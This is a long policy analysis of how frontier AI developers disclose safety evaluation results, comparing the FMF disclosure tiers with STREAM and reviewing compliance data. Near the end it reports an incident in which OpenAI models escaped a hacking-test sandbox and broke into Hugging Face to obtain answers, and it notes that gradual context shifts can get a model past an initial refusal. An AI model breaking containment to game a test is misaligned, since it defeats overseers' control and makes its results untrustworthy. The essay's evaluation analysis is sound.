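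Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable to support enough assessors. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A shared fund would weaken the link between one company's payment and one assessor's verdict, but it would help less if the companies also chose which assessors to fund.

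No funding arrangement can give an assessor access to a company that does not want one. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, the developer cooperated in 12. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can test such models without the developer's involvement once they are public, but that is too late to influence the release, and METR cannot see what the developer keeps inside the company.

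## How much detail can be published safely

An assessor inside a company can read details that the public cannot, but someone still has to decide which details to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers favour caution and STREAM favours disclosure, but a single report can follow both on most items.

### Comparing the tiers with STREAM

| Item | FMF tiers | STREAM | Can one report follow both? |
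|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks, or mostly private if the possible harm is very large | Type of actor, kind of misuse, and the AI capabilities that would help | Yes, with a short public version |
| Elicitation methods | Trusted networks; hours of work and general principles may be public | A list of methods; a detailed description for full credit | Only in part |
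| Sample question | One public question, with hazardous details blacked out | One public question and answer, with major parts blacked out if necessary | Yes |
| Detailed interpretation | Trusted networks, with a general public summary | The conclusion, the evidence for it, and what would have changed it | Mostly |
| Private test set | Only those who need it for a decision, with some sharing among evaluators | Number of questions, their format, and the origin of the answer key | Yes |

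The conflict over threat models is mostly about how much detail makes one complete. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer worries about a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, for whom laboratory technique is a major obstacle. This description identifies the group without giving readers a plan to follow. The Frontier Model Forum reserves "fully specified" threat models for trusted networks but does not define the term, so a cautious company could withhold even a description like this one.

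At least one FMF member publishes an outline of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company looked for scenarios in which the model could help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm. It lists the kinds of evidence behind the scenarios and calls the estimates of harm highly uncertain, but leaves out the scenarios.

The main disagreement is over how much to publish about elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's capabilities. To get full credit under STREAM, a report must explain how the testers designed their prompts and describe any data they used for further training. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the specifics of such training data private, even from trusted networks. It notes in a footnote that many experts wanted elicitation methods to be public, but that there was no consensus.

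"Elicitation" covers details with very different risks. One is the number of attempts testers give the model. In the Claude Opus 4 report, Anthropic gives an average score of 0.45 on a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 0.81. Anthropic considers the average more realistic because a malicious user could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. Readers can dispute that judgment only because both figures are public. Publishing the number of attempts does not help an attacker, since anyone can ask a question 30 times.

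The number of refusals is similarly harmless to publish and can matter just as much. SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 64.7% on a test about human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the questions on the test. A reader who saw only the two scores would think Claude Opus 4, the older model, was clearly stronger.

Under either standard, developers may withhold a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals. Most of the disagreement would disappear if the FMF split the category, making attempts, limits, refusals and ordinary tools public and keeping working attacks restricted. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared company reports in July 2025 and found that some named the tools and gave the number of attempts for particular tests, while others gave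 neither.

The two standards largely agree about sample questions, but STREAM also requires a sample answer and, for full credit, a statement of whether the question is typical. Its model example hides the organism and the steps of the procedure but shows the number of steps, the rough length of the answer, and that the question was of about average difficulty. Stating the difficulty is useful because a developer that chooses a harmless question to publish may also be choosing an easy one.

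Despite this agreement, three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, included no sample questions from the chemical and biological benchmarks, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). All three belong to the FMF or have a parent company that does, and in March 2025 the FMF had recommended publishing a redacted question. Caution under the tiers therefore cannot explain the omission.

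For interpretation, STREAM mainly requires developers to explain how they drew conclusions about risk from the scores. They can often do this without publishing the detailed analysis that worries the FMF. In its main biological uplift trial, Anthropic decided that a model would create significant extra risk if it multiplied participants' scores by at least five, and that anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable. Participants scored an average of 25% without the model and 63% with Claude Opus 4, or 2.53 times as much. This was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out a need for stronger safeguards. Readers can follow that decision without knowing which tasks the model helped with most.

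Private test sets are the easiest to report safely, because STREAM does not require developers to publish them. A report needs to describe the set and include one example question.

### Misuse, contamination and commercial secrecy

A developer may leave out a detail because it could help someone cause harm, because it would spoil future tests, or because a competitor could use it. These concerns often apply to the same detail, but they need different remedies.

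When the concern is misuse, redaction works if the hazardous part is easy to separate from the rest. An evaluator can remove the name of a virus from a question, and readers can still see whether the model had to recall a fact or diagnose a complicated failure. SecureBio similarly replaces sensitive objectives with a bracketed label in the quotations in its assessment of GPT-5.5.

Redacting the jailbreak from a report about it would leave almost nothing to read. Delaying publication until there is a fix works better, unless nobody can apply the fix everywhere. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, tested an open-source model on 1,010 prompts and withheld its name because it refused so few of them. People who have already downloaded such a model can keep using the old version, so its name might be just as sensitive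 a year later. But withholding the name also means that organisations using the model cannot tell that the warning applies to them.

Contamination means that a model scores well because it has seen the answers, not because it has the ability being tested. It can see them during training or, if it has internet access, during the test. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* leaves browsing models out of some comparisons for that reason. It also acknowledges some remaining risk from online discussions of ProtocolQA, even though OpenAI had rewritten the questions.

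The evidence for this risk is fairly good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a general reasoning benchmark. Anthropic had said that it trained the model only on the public training questions, but the training data also included the public test questions. The first results chart showed scores on the public test set, so Anthropic replaced them with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

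The natural remedy for contamination is for the developer to hold some questions out of both publication and training. Publishing one question from a set of 350 would expose less than 0.3% of the test. Hiding the name of a virus in a published question would do little to prevent contamination, since a model could still learn the rest of the question and its answer.

An unpublished question is still a poor test if its answer is already in the scientific literature. Anthropic found a small amount of this leakage in some of the computational biology tasks used to test Claude Opus 4, where the model could get very high scores from its existing knowledge or by searching the literature. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this, so the testers needed problems whose answers nobody had published.

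Attestation, which only STREAM asks for, is best suited to commercial secrets. A company may have spent months finding a way to improve its models' performance, and a competitor could copy the method from a full public description in a day.

However, readers need to know who is vouching for the results. Google DeepMind says that outside testers' findings about Gemini 3 Pro's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities were consistent with its own. Its report summarises those findings but does not name the testers, so readers cannot judge their expertise or look for a conflict of interest.

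Commercial secrets usually lose value over time, so a company could publish its methods after its competitors have adopted newer ones. New models could still learn from old test questions, however, so a developer should wait to publish those until it no longer needs them.

### Evidence that published details cause harm

There is very little evidence on whether details from a published safety evaluation have ever helped anyone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum bases its argument on possible harms and cites no actual case. McCaslin and colleagues list kinds of information that would be dangerous to publish, such as little-known facts about specific pathogens, but describe no incident in which someone got that information from a model report.

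This is only weak evidence that publication is safe. Serious biological attacks are rare, and someone planning one would have no reason to reveal what they had read. Developers have also withheld many of the riskiest details, so nobody has seen the effects of publishing them. Developers could look for smaller signs, such as their users imitating a method soon after a report describes it. Finding none would not prove that publication is safe, since an attacker could use another company's model or one running on their own computer.

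Without good data, it makes sense to ask how a detail could help an attacker. An attacker can copy a working jailbreak. It is much harder to see how the number of questions in a benchmark, the format of the answers or the experts' average score could help. The precautionary rule is therefore reasonable for jailbreaks, but it is a weak reason to leave out facts that readers need to interpret a score.

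Attention hazards are harder to judge, but companies and assessors already publish high scores. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test and outperformed every expert who had taken it. Once a score like that is public, hiding the test's format would do little to reduce the attention and would mainly prevent readers from working out what the score means.

### Three omissions from 2025 model reports

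The problems caused by leaving details out are easier to document. Reed and colleagues describe three cases from the same spring 2025 reports, which were among the most detailed available at the time.

#### The answer format in OpenAI's o3 report

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and testers can run it in two formats. In the easier one, the model chooses a single correct answer. In the harder one, it must choose all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. On a question with five options, a random guess has a 20% chance of being right in the easier format, but only about a 3% chance in the harder one if any combination of options could be correct.

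OpenAI used the easier format, in which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, which it recommends, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of work. If both models answered all 322 questions in the version that SecureBio describes, chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the 9-point gap. Even on the cautious assumption that each model had its own random set of questions, the 95% interval for o3's lead would run from about 1.5 to 16.5 percentage points.

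The format also changes how o3 compares with people. In the easier format, o3 scored about one and a half times the human average of 40% that OpenAI reported. In the harder format, it scored about twice the 22.1% average that Anthropic reported for SecureBio's experts. The two human averages may come from different groups of people or questions, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures could easily underestimate o3's lead over experts.

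OpenAI stated in its report that the model had to select one answer, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not account for the whole change. But OpenAI did not warn in the report that the easier format might no longer distinguish between strong models. In the same report, it clearly explained how and why it had changed the format of ProtocolQA.

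Such a warning can be short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the July 2026 version of the virology test, which has 279 questions. It says that the developers ran only the 107 text-only questions, not the 172 that required images, and that the results do not show how the model would perform on the full test. These details would not help anyone misuse the model.

#### Missing human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro

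Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was better, but not whether it was approaching expert level or had passed it. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

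The virology comparison is not quite fair because the experts took a harder format than the model did, which makes the model look stronger than it would on equal terms. Google DeepMind could have explained this difference in a sentence while giving the human scores.

None of the usual reasons for secrecy applies to the expert scores. They came from published research about the benchmarks, so they were neither hazardous nor commercially secret, and repeating an average score does not reveal the test questions. The FMF also includes the human baseline in its public tier.

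Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published in May, explains that the company ran each benchmark 100 times with the answers in a different order each time, in case the model favoured certain positions. This makes the score more precise, but readers still need something to compare it with. In November, the company's report on Gemini 3 Pro again compared the results with those of earlier Gemini models, but its text gave no human scores.

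#### The 33 private questions in the Claude Opus 4 report

Anthropic disclosed a good deal about one test in the Claude Opus 4 report, a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience wrote the questions, outside experts graded the answers, and people with three levels of training provided the baselines. Anthropic set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on at least 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also warned that human grading made the scores unreliable.

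Readers can check part of this reasoning. A score of 17 out of 33 has a 95% interval of about 35% to 68% by Wilson's formula, well below the threshold of roughly 80%. But the report describes the threshold as matching or beating the experts and the score as answering better than them, so readers cannot tell how Anthropic counted ties. Ties could have brought the model closer to the threshold.

The larger gap is that Anthropic did not show a question or describe the kinds of tasks in the set. Reed and colleagues point out that the questions might have required the model to recall facts or reason through a plan, and the answers might have been short summaries or detailed technical accounts. A low score on simple recall would be much more reassuring than a low score on difficult planning problems.

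Anthropic had good reasons to keep most of the questions private, since they concerned weapons and the company might want to reuse them. It could still have described the types of task and published one question with the sensitive parts blacked out. If even that was too risky, a government institute could have read the questions and stated in the report how difficult they were.

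## Whether developers follow the standards voluntarily

A developer can follow a standard to different degrees. It can endorse the standard, for example by signing a public commitment. It can publish something on the subject, such as a model report with a safety section. Or it can publish the particular facts the standard specifies.

A developer that pledges to share its safety evaluation results might never publish any, or might publish a report that leaves out serious risks. The pledge then does nothing for people who need to know about those risks, and they may even be worse off for trusting it.

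Companies do not sign up to the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, so most of the evidence about endorsement comes from the broader promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every answer and agreed on 76% before discussing the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

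The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies.

The gap does not show that joining the FMF makes a company more open. The members include some of the richest companies in the world, and they had to publish safety guidelines to join. Membership also earned most of them a point, because one of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks. That point adds only about three percentage points, so it explains little of the gap.

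A company could also score low without breaking a promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but never described how would have scored zero on the commitment to protect them. Within public reporting, companies scored best on information that also helps them sell their models. All 16 reported what their models could do, but even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations.

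The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies agreed to release details of their risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that by December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. All six FMF members had published one, as had six of the other 14 companies: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

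IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. The other six signatories had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Inflection from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories failed to keep this promise, but so did five companies from elsewhere.

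Some developers still had no safety framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The 2026 index lists no framework for Mistral or for Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

A company can also keep its promise to publish a framework but later weaken the framework's requirements, which a count of published frameworks would not reveal. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

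### Late and missing reports

Even developers that usually publish model reports have released important models without one. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model report. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul.

Google published a report some weeks later, but critics found it thin. A spokesperson told Fortune that a more complete safety report would appear "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions with extra training in areas such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave quite differently from the model they are based on.

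According to the Future of Life Institute, the report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro for more details of the evaluations. This avoids repetition, but readers have to work out which details still apply.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and planned no safety report for it, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments give this explanation some support. Wang and colleagues note that the version OpenAI signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time.

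But Anthropic's tests of GPT-4.1 that summer showed that a model can be easy to misuse without being the most capable one. A report on GPT-4.1's safeguards would have been useful even if its dangerous capabilities were no greater than those of earlier models.

xAI gave less explanation. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. The company had not made the White House commitments, but it had signed the ones in Seoul. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no safety testing. According to Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI’s newest model, Grok 4*, he said that xAI had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The public therefore had an adviser's word that tests had taken place and no way to judge them. xAI did publish a report for the next version, Grok 4.1.

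### Published test results for nine leading models

For the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collected documents that nine companies had made public by 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five companies all scored below 1.0.

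These grades depend not only on safety reporting but also on military contracts, protection for whistleblowers, and whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could publish every test result and still lose marks for disagreeing with that call. The documents behind the grades are therefore more useful for judging whether developers follow the reporting standards. The table shows whether the Institute found published tests of each company's leading model in five areas of risk.

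| Model and company | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research and development | Deception or misalignment | Manipulation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
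| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No | One benchmark score | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the four companies at the top belong to the FMF or have a parent company that does. The split is not simply between American and foreign companies, since xAI published less than its American rivals and Mistral published as little as DeepSeek.

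A "yes" means only that the company published something. xAI's report on Grok 4.1, for example, gave scores but no risk level. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding software flaws, but did not connect the score to a risk assessment, so readers could not tell whether Z.ai thought the model's fairly good ability to find flaws was dangerous.

Reviewers also complained that no company had run an uplift trial on the model in the table. The Institute's own evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions early results from a laboratory uplift trial, but some of that evidence comes from the report on the previous model, so the trial may not have used the new one.

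The "no" entries are more serious for companies that let people download their models, as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do, because these companies cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey, so they gave no explanation in it.

Meta's safety reporting became more detailed within a year. In April 2025, critics said its report on Llama 4 was as thin as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A year later, Meta's report on Muse Spark had about 19 pages on biological and chemical risks alone. In it, Meta acknowledged that the model met the company's threshold for high risk without safeguards, and explained why it believed the safeguards had reduced that risk enough for release.

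The improvements in 2026 were due partly to legal requirements, not just voluntary standards. California now requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The Institute also notes that companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

### Chinese developers' releases

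SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and nine of those results were available by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

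The definition of a result was fairly broad, covering tests of harmful answers, privacy, refusals and jailbreaks as well as dangerous capabilities. But a general statement that a company tests its models did not count. DeepSeek, for example, describes its safety evaluations and attack tests in a public document about how it trains models, but readers cannot connect that description to a result for a specific release.

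The figure of 3.6% may still make the companies look more secretive than they are. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately and did not apply one model's results to the others. If a company released ten sizes of a model and published tests of only the largest, it would score 10%. The count also included 116 research models, which a company might reasonably document less thoroughly than a product. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, and it gave no comparable figure for American developers.

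These problems do not affect its finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This agrees with the Institute's findings for the three Chinese models in the table.

Chinese companies may tell their government more than they tell the public. The Future of Life Institute says Chinese rules require developers to register algorithms and assess the security of some services before launch. A company that has satisfied the regulator may see little reason to publish a voluntary report too. But the Institute found no binding national rule on frontier risks, so officials may not receive test results for biological or loss-of-control risks either.

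### Three reports compared with STREAM

A published result may still lack facts that readers need. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked for these facts by comparing the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. They chose one public report on a frontier model from each company, and included only companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. Each report also had to contain enough information to make the comparison worthwhile.

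For most tests, two researchers separately judged whether the report satisfied each criterion in full, in part or not at all. One researcher did the first assessment of the Gemini report because time was short. All three researchers then discussed every judgement and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

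Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, so a single test never has to meet more than 23. For 16 of those 23, at least one report gave the minimum information for at least one test. No report met the other seven. Eight of the 16 received full credit in at least one report.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and every individual test scored well below it. Counting partial credit, the o3 report met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions on biological risks. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

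The seven missing items included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how results from several tests would combine to change its overall view. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when developers rely on expert judgement, and suggest publishing a rough list of warning signs that the company could revise later.

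All three reports came out before STREAM, so these numbers don't measure compliance with it, but they provide a baseline for later progress. They probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry, because Reed and colleagues deliberately chose detailed reports, and some other companies had not published a report for their leading model.

The scores also depend on the judgement of three people who helped write the standard. Other readers might be more or less strict about whether a description of elicitation is detailed enough. Giving the companies a chance to object reduces the risk of simple mistakes, but it does not make the scores independent.

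The FMF's tiers, by contrast, had been public for four to 15 weeks when the three reports appeared. The missing sample questions and Gemini's missing human baseline are therefore some evidence that developers comply weakly with the tiers. But three reports are a very small sample, and OpenAI had only about a month to act on the advice.

Nobody appears to have published a similar STREAM score for a 2026 model report. Such a score would show whether developers have adopted the easy improvements. Scoring reports against the tiers would be harder because the tiers do not require developers to list what they withheld.

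Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. However, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic stopped disclosing some information about contaminated training data in its 2026 system card.

### Missing settings in published benchmark results

The Evaluation Cards project covers many more models but addresses simpler questions. Reuel and colleagues collected nearly 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks measure general abilities rather than safety, so the findings show how developers and other evaluators usually report tests, not how they treat dangerous capabilities.

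For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was usually missing, as was the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Outside evaluators did somewhat better than developers. In 180 cases where both had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records contained none. The developers' figure may be this low partly because the project's software searched databases and leaderboards, which might not include a setting that a developer mentioned in a footnote to a long report.

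Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere, because their software had matched detailed background records to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The figure is good evidence that readers cannot easily find the documentation in one place, but weaker evidence that nobody wrote it.

Published scores are also rarely checked. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Without the evaluation settings, readers often cannot tell why.

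### The decline in the Transparency Index

Another project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures how much companies disclose about their whole business, using 100 indicators that cover safety, training data and the effects of models on society. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 for 13 companies in December 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the new average as 40.

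Scores fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators, made some harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time. Of these four, xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 points each, Alibaba scored 26, and DeepSeek scored 32. A fairer comparison uses only the nine companies scored in both years. Seven of them scored lower, including Meta, which fell by 29 points, and Mistral, which fell by 37. IBM and Writer improved, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history.

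Companies also became less willing to report on their own transparency. In 2024, 74% of those the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and may have missed some of what these companies had published.

A company can report well on safety and score low. Anthropic, for example, could describe its biological tests in detail and still lose points for saying little about its training data. But the drop in participation is a bad sign for any standard that relies on companies filling in a form.

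### Why some developers publish more than others

Cost is a good explanation for missing tests, because a developer has to pay experts to write questions, grade answers and provide a human baseline, and a small company may not be able to afford this. It does not explain well why developers leave out facts they already have, such as the number of questions in a test, which takes a minute to write down. Wealth also does not predict openness very well, since Alibaba and Meta are among the largest technology companies and scored far below IBM in the Transparency Index.

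Time pressure can explain why a safety report is late, but not why one never appears. Companies want to release a model before a competitor does, and safety staff may still be writing the report when the model is ready. Of the 31 Chinese models with published safety results, 22 had none published by launch day. A late report still lets researchers check the methods, but it does not help a hospital that had to decide in the first week whether its staff could use the model.

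Competition gives companies a reason to withhold anything a rival could copy. This may explain why Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several others disclosed no basic information about their models, such as their size, in the Transparency Index, and why details about elicitation are missing. But companies in the same market made very different choices, so Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company values transparency rather than to industry-wide pressures.

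Customers may influence how open a company is. In the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest. A bank that buys an AI system may ask for documentation before it signs a contract, while someone who downloads a chatbot usually won't. Four companies are too few to establish that customers have this effect, but it would help explain IBM's high score.

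Liability could also make companies cautious about publishing results. If a developer reports that its model gives dangerous advice and then releases the model, a victim's lawyer could use the report to argue that the company knew about the risk. Leading developers already face a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. But a company that publishes nothing may also have trouble convincing a court that it was careful, and none of these studies tests whether fear of lawsuits reduces reporting.

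Security is the best reason for withholding certain details, such as a working jailbreak or a full account of how a company protects its model weights, but it cannot justify withholding a whole report. In the study of the White House commitments, 11 of the 16 companies got no credit for weight security. But for each of the three questions on that subject, Wang and colleagues found at least one company that had satisfied it, so it was possible to disclose something about weight security without helping thieves.

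These reasons do not explain some of the differences that Reed and colleagues found. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind published confidence intervals for its results, and only the other two published human scores. If either detail had been too expensive, commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish, a direct competitor probably would not have published it. More likely, each team had its own habits and nobody checked the report against a common list.

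## Whether the standards are revised as fast as evaluation methods change

A common checklist could make model reports more consistent, but only while its questions fit the tests developers run. The FMF's reporting tiers date from March 2025 and STREAM from August 2025. Developers have since rewritten or replaced many of their tests, but neither standard appears to have a second edition.

### Why reporting standards age

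A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card for new versions of two models, reports that some of the company's tests for answers that break its content rules had become relatively saturated, so it introduced harder ones. OpenAI built the new tests around real conversations in which its existing models were still giving poor answers, so a low score does not mean that a model fails as often in everyday use.

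Saturation can also make a reporting requirement less useful. Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline has to explain why. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a baseline may be of little use to readers once weaker models have scored far above human experts. If that becomes true of most tests, every developer will give the same explanation, and readers will need another way to judge a score. One option is to ask a panel of specialists what scores would worry them. In an invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that 45–65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning.

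Tests are also moving from single questions to long conversations and tasks. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations (reported by the journalist Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). For example, a model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user gradually changes the context.

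Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, create further problems for testers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI reported. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers. Readers of a report on such a test need to know how the testers contained the agent and checked for cheating. STREAM understandably has no specific criterion for either, since it is a checklist for question sets.

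Another problem is that the FMF's tiers treat scaffolding as an enhancement whose details should go only to trusted networks. That made more sense when most people used models through a chat window. Companies now sell agents with tools built in, so an attacker can often use the product as a customer and learn most of what a description of ordinary scaffolding would reveal.

New areas of risk also appear. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published briefs on agents that use biological tools and on testing models in several languages. OpenAI's August system card included the company's first dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to hacking or AI self-improvement, but someone still has to write the criteria for those areas.

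Rapid improvement in AI models makes it harder to keep standards current. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. A test whose hardest task takes a person an hour could become too easy well before the next annual review.

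### Comparable results or current tests

A developer that keeps the same test for years can show how its models have changed, but the test may become too easy or too different from real use. Replacing the test solves that problem, but the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones.

OpenAI acknowledges this in the August system card. It warns that scores from earlier system cards should generally not be "considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details change. The exceptions are the older models that it included in the new tables. As a result, even a complete set of OpenAI's system cards cannot be used to plot a reliable trend.

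The virology test discussed earlier shows how large the problem can be. OpenAI scored o3 at 59% with the easier answer format, while SecureBio scored it at 44% with the harder one. By August 2026 OpenAI had switched to the harder format. If a new model now scored 59%, a reader who compared it with OpenAI's old figure would see no progress, although the real gain over o3 would be about 15 points.

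OpenAI's tests on mental health and self-harm changed even more. In the standard version, a model continues a fixed conversation and the grader judges its final reply. In the new version, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and the grader judges every reply. If a model gave nine acceptable replies followed by a harmful one, the standard version would record a failure and the new one 90% compliance. Models also no longer face quite the same test, because the simulated user responds differently to each.

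It is also not always clear that a new test is more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, did significantly worse than its predecessor on the new self-harm test. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in online experiments with the model, and it plans to investigate the difference. If OpenAI dropped the older test now, readers would have only the result that it cannot yet explain.

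OpenAI handled a change to its medical tests better. Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, which lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. OpenAI published both scores and the length, so readers can check the adjustment and, if the rest of the test is the same, compare the unadjusted score with older ones.

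### Keeping old and new results connected

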